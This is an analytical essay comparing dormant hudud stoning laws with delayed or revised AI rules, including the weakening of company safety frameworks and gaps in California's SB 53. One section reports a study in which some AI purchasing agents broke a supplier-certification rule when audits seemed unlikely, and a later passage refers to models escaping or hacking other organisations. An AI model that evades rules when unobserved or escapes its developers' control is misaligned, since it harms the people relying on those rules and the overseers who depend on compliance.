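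Abolitionists deny that the punishment binds Muslims today, or that it ever should have. *Professor Abu Zahra*, a short profile of one of Egypt's leading jurists, recounts how he shocked a conference in Libya in 1972 by rejecting stoning. Borhani and Radmand think Iran's Guardian Council would block abolition even if most of the public demanded it. *Navigating Legal Impasses* (Islamic Law Blog, 2025) offers more hope. A decree by the Supreme Leader gave recognised religious minorities the same blood money (compensation for death or injury) as Muslims, and parliament wrote this into the 2013 code. Public pressure might one day produce a similar decision on corporal punishment.

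### Postponed AI laws

Governments have also delayed applying AI laws after adopting them. South Korea suspended the fines, while the European Union and Colorado postponed the date when companies' duties begin.

| Law | What the government held back | Original date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Fines | 22 January 2026 | Duties in force, with no fines until at least January 2027 |
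| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act | The whole act | 1 February 2026 | Replaced before it took effect, with the new law due on 1 January 2027 |

South Korea's act requires companies, among other things, to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of systems used in sensitive fields such as health care and lending. A company that breaks certain duties can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The science ministry announced a grace period of at least a year so that companies could learn the rules, and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases. The duties are still legally binding, but the ministry that would impose the fines also decides when to begin, and it can extend the grace period without a vote in parliament.

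The EU's high-risk duties cover AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school, and AI used in products such as medical devices. Developers must manage the risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. The technical standards meant to explain how to do this fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties should start only once the standards were ready, with a final deadline after which they would apply anyway. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems used in such decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models have duties with a separate timetable.

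The missing standards were a problem, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets requirements nobody has spelled out. But a delay also rewards companies that did not prepare. A business that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained nothing by being on time, and its competitors have learned that a deadline may move if enough of them are unready.

A postponed rule can be replaced before anyone has to obey it, as Colorado's AI Act was. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. It would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. In August 2025 legislators tried to rewrite it in a special session, could not agree, and moved the start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower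 law that drops the general duty of care. The new law mostly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them and to explain decisions that go against them.

The postponement gave opponents five more months to argue for a weaker law, but supporters also used the time to save part of the original. Without it, companies might have had to comply with rules that even the governor thought unworkable.

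### Why some halts held and others failed

Iran's halt failed in 2006 partly because it depended on many judges, who faced no known penalty for ignoring it. Brunei's depends on its ruler, whom no judge or official can overrule, and it has held for seven years. A halt that relies on a single ruler is easy both to enforce and to end. Sudan suspended amputations in 1985, but General Omar al-Bashir seized power in 1989 and enacted a new hudud code in 1991.

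Another difference is whether people who respect the halt have a lawful alternative. Before 2013, an Iranian judge who convicted a married person of adultery and did not order stoning was breaking the code. Since then, judges have been able to propose another penalty. That change probably did more to make the halt last than repeating the announcement would have, although known stonings had already stopped in 2009.

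Pressure from abroad also seems to have mattered in Iran, where stonings stopped around the time the Ashtiani case made them most embarrassing. But the halt there has outlasted the worldwide campaign, as Brunei's has the attention to its hotels. Governments may need pressure to stop using a penalty, but once they have stopped, resuming it would bring back the protests and gain them little.

In AI law, most of the lasting pressure is for delay. Companies that would have to pay for compliance lobby every year, while people whom an automated system might wrongly reject for a job rarely know it and have little reason to follow when a rule takes effect. A new deadline can therefore slip for the same reasons as the old one.

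The AI delays have one advantage over Brunei's moratorium, which has no end date and continues if nobody acts. A postponed law takes effect unless someone stops it. The EU's legislators would have to pass another amendment, and defend it in public, to delay the high-risk duties again. South Korea's ministry has much more freedom, because it promised only that the grace period would last at least a year. It can start imposing fines from 22 January 2027, and if it does not, companies will want to know whether it has set a new date.

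## Checking whether the rule has been rewritten

A suspended rule can come back into use because its text still exists. Once its authors rewrite it, the old duty is gone unless someone adopts it again. People who consider a text sacred are likely to leave it alone and stop applying it, while people who can edit their own text are likely to change it before it causes them much trouble. The stoning laws and the AI rules mostly fit this pattern, with exceptions on both sides.

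### How little the stoning laws have changed

Pakistan, Iran, Mauritania, Sudan, Brunei, Kelantan and the northern Nigerian states all still have stoning in their statutes. When legislators there have amended hudud laws, they have usually changed other provisions. Sudan's transitional government abolished the death penalty for apostasy in 2020, a year after Omar al-Bashir fell from power, but kept stoning. Legislators who regard a penalty as sacred are still willing to amend the law to make it stricter. In 2018 Mauritania's parliament made the death penalty mandatory for blasphemy and apostasy, even for offenders who repent, although the country has not executed anyone since 1987.

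Pakistan made a larger change with the Protection of Women Act, which President Musharraf signed on 1 December 2006. The act moved rape from the Zina Ordinance back to the penal code, where courts can convict on ordinary evidence. Sex with a girl under sixteen became rape whether or not she consented. The act also replaced the lesser, ta'zir version of zina (extramarital sex) with a penal code offence called fornication, which carries up to five years in prison instead of ten. Police can no longer arrest a couple because someone accuses them of fornication; the accuser must bring two eyewitnesses to a judge. Courts may not turn a failed rape complaint into a charge against the woman.

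Parliament rewrote the parts of the ordinance that had put thousands of people in jail but kept stoning, a penalty that nobody had ever carried out. Even so, religious parties boycotted the vote, and in 2010 the Federal Shariat Court held parts of the act invalid. The government appealed, and the act has stayed in force. Trying to delete stoning would have met much stronger resistance and would not have released anyone from prison.

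Legislators in Aceh dropped stoning from a bill that had never become law because the governor refused to sign it in 2009. A later parliament passed a law in 2014 that prescribes a hundred lashes for zina whether or not the offender is married, which is the penalty in verse 24:2 of the Quran. Because the new bill left stoning out, nobody had to vote to repeal a punishment set by God. Iranian legislators also tried to leave stoning out of their new penal code, but the Guardian Council could insist on putting it back.

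### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger security and stricter controls on use for more capable models (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models outgrew its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the framework.

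Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. It would also test every three months to catch later improvements. The tests were meant to give a warning well before the model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning, Anthropic would pause training and investigate, unless the next level's security was ready. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place.

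The policy allowed for revision from the start. The board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The policy anticipated a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models from Anthropic.

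Anthropic then loosened the promise in two steps.

| Version | If safeguards were not ready | What rivals' behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Restrictions could loosen in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | Take temporary measures that were just as protective, and pause training of equally capable models until security caught up | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
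| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, or to match rivals that all had strong safeguards |

The first step attracted little attention, partly because Anthropic kept describing the policy in the old terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

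### What version 3.0 removed and added

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that they were safe, but passing them did not show that the models were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to provide the safeguards planned for the higher levels, since the research organisation RAND had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

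The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds the argument that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful will lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

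Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause and a promise to delete a model's weights if Anthropic could not secure them. It turned security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards but did not lower any it already had in place.

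In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and internal models that pose significant extra risks. Some reports must go to outside reviewers. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade itself on but does not have to meet. If a rival develops a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it.

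Most of the new duties require Anthropic to explain a danger, whereas the old duty required it to stop. Williams and Freund point out that a report in which Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk but justified a release would not cause the same alarm as a pause. But the reports can also reveal risks below any threshold, which the old duty did not address.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old policy worked well at the level Anthropic had reached. It got many departments to cooperate on stopping users from extracting help with biological weapons, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the required security in that time without something like a halt,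 possibly for years. He thought halting would be a mistake while rivals kept going. He also felt that the prospect of a halt was distorting the company's risk assessments, since staff who reported that a model had crossed a threshold might have stopped the company's work.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Neither critic wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka calls that policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to violate the rule.

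Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. Much earlier, a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* had called the company's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception for rivals' behaviour, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly. This is a good defence of the announcement, but it also implies that the promise was never likely to stop the company when stopping would seriously set it back. Someone who had read only the policy in 2023 would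 have predicted a pause. They would have had a better chance of predicting the rewrite if they had also asked what Anthropic would lose by pausing and who could change the policy.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. To do so, it must confirm that the rival has really done this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

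Suppose OpenAI's safeguards against a certain misuse would stop 95 per cent of attempts and a rival's would stop 20 per cent. The argument for the clause is that a determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards may prevent little harm while driving customers away. But the clause would also let OpenAI lower its safeguards a long way and still be more protective than the rival, which would give attackers two weak systems to choose from. If other companies have the same clause, the least careful developer can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI's condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

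Google DeepMind added a provision of this kind in September 2025 that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. No legislature has made a stoning penalty depend on whether neighbouring countries apply theirs, though governments do care what other countries think of them.

### xAI's promise of outside testing

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework that committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version dropped this commitment and said only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Reading an unredacted report is very different from attacking a model to see whether its safeguards hold. The August version also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases into something xAI "may" do. The company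 published no explanation for the changes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports these changes and also found that the August version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The release had no model card, the document in which developers usually report their test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share them. So xAI ignored a promise that was still in its framework, even though it could have edited the framework first.

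### Scoring what the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions, with the four areas weighted equally. A company got nothing for a practice its framework did not mention and up to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "may consider" earned less than "will". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

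Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, for the version before 3.0, and OpenAI was next at 33. Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent. The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, because aviation has had decades of accidents to learn from and AI companies have not. That does less to excuse scores below 54 per cent, because at least one company had already put each of the commitments needed to reach that score in writing.

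The researchers judged only the texts. A company may do more or less than it promises, and a well-described process can still be a bad one. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

Some companies have little need to revise their frameworks, partly because the wording is so vague. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. If a framework requires only that risk stay "acceptable", a company can release almost any model without breaking or changing the rule.

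### Counting announced and unannounced changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how companies changed their frameworks and how much they told readers about the changes. He collected every public version he could find from the same twelve companies and traced twelve revisions by seven of them. He counted any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, as a commitment, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. He classed a change as material if it affected things such as what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act or how firmly it bound the company.

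He then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post. A change was announced if a reader of the account would learn what had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account only named the kind of commitment involved, and silent if the account did not mention it at all. Eight of the revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The share that readers could not properly identify was

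(118 + 134) / 392 = 64 per cent,

or 30 per cent if partly announced changes count as announced. These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of its 88 changes, and the revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

| Company and date | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Did the company announce the change? |
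|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside researchers and governments to test models | Outside testing at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold at, for example, double the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress | Progress well above "historical rates" | Partly, as definitions it had "sharpened" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Partly, as "adjusting" the schedule |
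| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Yes |

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments (230) weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. If we also count the 173 new commitments as changes, the share falls to slightly less than half (230 of 480). Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because Zhu counts dropping a promise to pause the same as holding a meeting less often. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, however, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

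Companies failed to announce 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. They left out similar shares entirely, at 33 and 30 per cent, so most of the gap comes from companies being vague about weakenings more often. Zhu does not claim to know whether companies do this to protect their reputations or because their staff are more eager to describe new measures they have worked on.

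The lower estimate of silent changes is the least reliable figure in the study. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the higher estimate moved only from 67 to 64. Versions of Claude did the first coding and most of the checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the policies that account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published his data, so others can repeat the coding. Nobody has done the same count for other kinds of rules, such as banks' risk policies, so there is nothing to compare the results with.

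### Telling learning from retreat

The first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist, so some of their rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. This is plausibly a case of learning, because the company identified a specific problem and outsiders can later check whether the tests became more thorough. Refusing to revise a rule can also do harm. Pakistan kept its Zina Ordinance essentially unchanged for twenty-seven years, and women went to jail because of flaws that judges had pointed out in the early 1980s.

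Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser rule is a betrayal. This is reasonable, but outsiders often can't do it because the evidence is inside the company. They can at least check when the rule changed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level, so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the change, and its stated reason was that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. That may well be right, but a company that changes a standard a week before it has to meet it probably already knows which version it can meet.

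xAI's removal of its thresholds looks worse. It came the month after a model had exceeded them, and the company gave no reason at all.

But a company can change a rule that is about to apply without retreating from it. In February 2026 Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It reworded this in April and again in July. Under the July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is reached if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The second test excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress from accelerating. This made the threshold harder to reach in at least one respect, yet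 Anthropic announced in November that it had reached it.

Checking what a rule requires once it applies is often more useful than checking the wording of its threshold. Under version 3.0, reaching the research threshold leads to reports, outside review and ambitious security projects, but no automatic halt. Anthropic made its most important concession in February, when it changed those consequences. A reader who afterwards followed only the threshold's wording would have missed that change.

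Readers need the old texts to make such comparisons, but companies do not always keep them available. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from its website. The Internet Archive has copies of many older frameworks, and the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, records changes to AI companies' policies.

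SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general description, so Zhu proposes requiring it to list every material change and state whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. Legislators already have to do something similar. When Pakistan's parliament amended the Zina Ordinance in 2006, the act had to specify each section it was changing, so opponents could see which provisions they were losing.

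## Deciding whether to repeal, repair or keep an unused rule

Whether an unused rule is a problem depends on what applying it would do. Many people are glad that Pakistan has never stoned anyone, because they see stoning itself as the harm to prevent. But if a rule requires an AI company to halt, test or report, and nobody applies it when the occasion comes, people lose the protection they adopted it for.

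There are exceptions on both sides. Believers who think God commands courts to apply hudud punishments see disuse as a failure, although Ali Gomaa, Egypt's former Grand Mufti, thought the unused law was working as intended. Halting training over a model that turns out to be harmless delays useful work needlessly. Unlike a stoning, though, that mistake can be reversed, because the company can resume training.

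A rule can also change how people behave without anyone applying it, and that affects whether it is worth keeping.

### Voting laws with one-franc fines

In 1951 five Swiss cantons (states) fined citizens who did not vote. The usual fine was one franc, worth less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty to vote, at different times, while Schaffhausen kept it. In *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, Funk (2004) compared turnout across all the cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. She controlled for lasting differences between cantons, nationwide trends, and changes in age, education, unemployment and population.

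Abolishing the duty to vote lowered turnout by about ten percentage points on average, or six if populous cantons are given more weight. A one-franc fine seems too small to explain this. Postal voting saved people a trip to the polls but did not noticeably raise turnout, so small burdens do not seem to have mattered much. Funk concludes that the legal duty itself had led people to vote.

Individual cantons differed widely from that average, though. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and hardly at all in Zurich. Aargau had abolished the duty when about 80 per cent of its citizens still voted, so repeal made the most difference where most people were obeying the law. In St Gallen, turnout had already dropped sharply before repeal. When Funk allowed for each canton's own long-term trend, only Aargau still showed a clear effect. Officials also collected the fines, which reminded people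 of the duty, so these laws were not entirely unused.

The Indian state of Karnataka offers a cleaner test, because in 2015 it made voting compulsory in village council elections and deliberately did not enforce the law. Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan found that turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points compared with four other Indian states, according to ScienceBlog's *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout*. News coverage had made the law widely known. Comparisons across many countries suggest that enforcing penalties roughly doubles the effect, and that unenforced voting laws do not stop turnout from declining over time.

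Voting takes little time, and most people already think well of it. An unenforced law may likewise get an AI company to publish a document, but it is much less likely to make the company give up months of work on a new model.

### Britain's Section 28

An unused law can even restrain people it does not cover. Section 28 of Britain's Local Government Act 1988 banned local councils from promoting homosexuality through teaching or published material. *Prospect* notes that nobody used it successfully. The National Archives' *Section 28* describes a rare court challenge in 2000, in which a Scottish parent objected to a pamphlet called *Gay Sex Now* and then settled with the council.

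Section 28 had never applied to schools, as the minister Jacqui Smith told Parliament in 2000. But she also cited a survey of more than 300 secondary schools, in which 44 per cent of the teachers who replied said the law had made it harder to meet the needs of gay, lesbian and bisexual pupils. The researcher Debbie Epstein, who interviewed teachers in confidence, found that they ignored homophobic bullying wherever they could because they did not know how to comply with the law (Hansard (2000), the record of parliamentary proceedings).

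Some of these teachers may have blamed the law for a silence that parents or colleagues would have demanded anyway. But many stayed cautious even though the government had stated early on, in a circular, that the law would not prevent objective classroom discussion. Nobody wanted to become the test case, so no court ever showed them how little the law covered. A stoning law may similarly lead a couple in Brunei to hide their relationship because of a penalty that the Sultan has promised not to carry out, and no court record would show this effect.

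### AI agents and weak enforcement

Teachers overestimated what Section 28 could do to them. When people learn that a rule has little force, they may have less reason to obey it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether this is true of AI agents. The researchers had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and asked each to choose a supplier of printer toner. A state environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers repeated each version of the request 25 times.

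When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 34 per cent of trials and its Gemma 4 in 48 per cent, although five models still complied every time. The fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so even a company certain to be caught would have lost no money. Gemini complied in every trial again when the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200.

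News of enforcement also raised compliance. In a version with softer wording and a small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 92 per cent when the prompt included news that another company had been fined.

These results don't show how the people who run AI companies would respond to weak enforcement. The models were buying toner for an imaginary office and faced no real consequences. Executives also have to consider lawsuits, employees and reputation, and they can lobby to change a rule they dislike. The prompt introduced a low fine and a low risk of an audit together, so we can't separate their effects. The results are more directly relevant to companies that let AI agents make decisions the law regulates.

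### Old laws that officials revive

A law that has gone unused for decades still lets officials choose whom to use it against. *Dealing with Dead Crimes* (Johnson, 2022) collects American examples of laws that people openly break, officials have long ignored and most people no longer support. In the 1990s an Idaho prosecutor charged eight pregnant high-school girls and their boyfriends with fornication. Most of the girls were arrested after they applied for public assistance. In 2004 a Virginia man was convicted of adultery after his former lover told the police about their affair. In 2018 a New Jersey officer used a century-old law requiring bicycle bells to stop a Black cyclist who he thought was acting suspiciously.

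Disuse can also protect a law from challenge. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, partly because the state had enforced it only once in seventy-five years. Connecticut then prosecuted people under the ban, and the Court struck it down in 1965.

But reviving an old law is not always an abuse. In 1953 the Court allowed the prosecution of a restaurant in Washington that had refused to serve Black customers. The two laws dated from the years after the Civil War. Officials had not enforced them for more than seventy-five years, so the restaurant would have won if disuse had cancelled them.

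### Whether disuse can cancel a law

Some legal systems let long disuse cancel a law, under a doctrine called desuetude. Roman jurists held that people could make law by custom, so they could also unmake it that way. A law lapsed only if people had also openly ignored it for a long time, because disuse alone might mean that few people had broken it. Someone reviewing an unused rule can draw the same distinction by counting how often the rule could have been applied as well as how often it was.

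Johnson writes that Germany, Norway and, at times, Scotland have accepted the doctrine that a law can lapse through disuse, while France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and modern England have rejected it. In the United States, only West Virginia accepts it as a defence. In 1992, in a disciplinary case against a lawyer, Charles Printz, the state's highest court voided the part of an old law that barred crime victims from seeking repayment instead of prosecution. Under the test in Justice Neely's opinion, a criminal law can lapse if it forbids something that is not wrong in itself, people have openly and widely broken it for a long time, and officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it.

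Other American courts leave repeal to legislators. In the Washington restaurant case, the Supreme Court said that failure to enforce a law "does not result in its modification or repeal", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Prune the Tree*.

Opponents of stoning are unlikely to succeed by invoking desuetude, the doctrine that a law lapses through long disuse. Pakistan and Nigeria inherited much of their legal tradition from England, where courts reject the doctrine. Even West Virginia's test would probably not help, because it requires open violation and excludes acts that are wrong in themselves. Couples rarely commit zina (extramarital sex) openly, and supporters of the penalty consider it wrong in itself. The doctrine is also a poor fit for precautions. If it applied to AI safety rules, companies could get rid of one by openly breaking it for long enough while the state did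 nothing.

### Repealing the rule

Where courts will not cancel an unused law, only legislators can remove it. Anyone who thinks the state should never stone people has a strong reason to want repeal, because Iran resumed stoning after an official halt. Repeal would also spare women from living under a death sentence while they wait for an appeal court to free them.

Opponents of repeal may fear that it would look like approval of adultery. Funk's results give this fear some support, because repealing a compulsory voting law with a trivial penalty changed behaviour in at least one canton. But that result may not carry over to zina, which is usually private, whereas neighbours can see who votes. A legislature that repeals stoning can also keep a lesser penalty, as Aceh's did.

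Politics is usually the greater obstacle. Britain's Labour Party took office in 1997 intending to repeal Section 28 but did not manage it until 2003. The House of Lords resisted, and ministers worried about losing voters over a law that nobody had successfully used. Scotland's parliament repealed its version in 2000, even though a large majority of those who voted in a private ballot funded by a businessman wanted to keep it. A failed attempt to repeal a stoning law may leave it with more active defenders than before.

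Repealing an AI safety rule makes sense if the rule cannot work and gives people false confidence, or if a better one is ready to replace it. California's SB 53 is a poor candidate for repeal. Its incident clause did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but repealing the law would also remove duties that apply without an incident, such as publishing a safety framework.

### Keeping the rule as it is

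A rule meant for rare disasters should go unused most of the time, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Legislators who rewrite it after one incident may fit it too closely to that incident. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the law by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

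A weak law can also help a stronger one pass later. Prospect cites the Brady Act of 1993, which regulated gun sales in the United States. Buyers could easily get around it, but its framers had also wanted to show that gun-control advocates could beat the National Rifle Association in Congress. SB 53 may have had a similar effect, since New York and Illinois later passed AI safety laws with stronger requirements. And if people value what a law requires, it may not need enforcement. In the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*, Singh recommends unenforced compulsory voting as a "middle-ground policy".

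These are good reasons to keep a rule for a while, but they get weaker each time people could apply the rule and don't. After the Hugging Face breach, companies know that one kind of serious incident does not have to be reported. Legislators who leave the law unchanged are now choosing that result. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake.

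Keeping an unused stoning law means trusting every future ruler and judge not to apply it. That may satisfy legislators who want to affirm the penalty without seeing it carried out, but it gives the people at risk no lasting protection.

### Repairing the rule

Repairing a rule can make it harder to misuse. In 2006, Pakistan's parliament narrowed the lesser zina offences that had put thousands of people in jail. The proposed changes to SB 53 would mostly make it easier to apply.

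OpenAI itself made one of these proposals on 21 August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. An incident would count as serious if a model could have got past another organisation's security and exposed its confidential data. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout a model's development. Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for compulsory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days earlier.

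Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the original bill, welcomed the specific request. He wrote that legislators are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps to hear it from OpenAI. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both may be right. California's legislative session had only days left when OpenAI asked, and in November the Carnegie report still listed better information about serious incidents among the state's needs.

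The most important repair is to require reports before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report stolen models and losses of control even if no harm followed. More generally, they want reports of events likely to change what the government knows about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures at a company. They think the law can cover many kinds of event because each report is short, and that it can keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

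They also want a state agency to be able to write detailed reporting rules and investigate. A report under SB 53 doesn't have to explain how hard it was for a model to escape, how long the company took to notice, or whether earlier incidents should have warned it. Legislators cannot foresee every detail that will matter next time, and an agency can usually change its rules faster than they can amend a law. An agency can also weaken its rules quickly under pressure, so the law should set minimum requirements.

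Outside auditors could check whether a company follows its framework and reports what it should. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first American state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Auditors may be in place sooner under the White House accord, in which six companies agreed to hire theirs by 31 December 2026. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing what the auditors should check.

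An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company pays it and can replace it. Limited access can also weaken an audit. METR and Redwood Research, the two organisations that reviewed the Hugging Face breach, had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An audit law should therefore state which records the auditor may see, who receives the findings and who can dismiss the auditor.

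A public log of every change to a safety framework would take much less work, since the company already has the old and new text. Its main drawback is that it may encourage companies to make promises so vague that they never need changing. Auditors could help by pointing out commitments that nobody could check.

SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year. The review would be more useful if officials had to list events from the past year that they wanted to know about but the law did not cover. Some laws expire on a set date unless legislators renew them. Expiry dates would suit outdated criminal laws, because someone would have to defend each one in public to keep it. They would be risky for a precautionary rule, because a deadlocked legislature would let the rule lapse.

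### Rewriting the trigger of an incident rule

The effect of new wording is easiest to judge by trying it on events that have already happened. Suppose California replaced SB 53's clause on deceptive models with this one:

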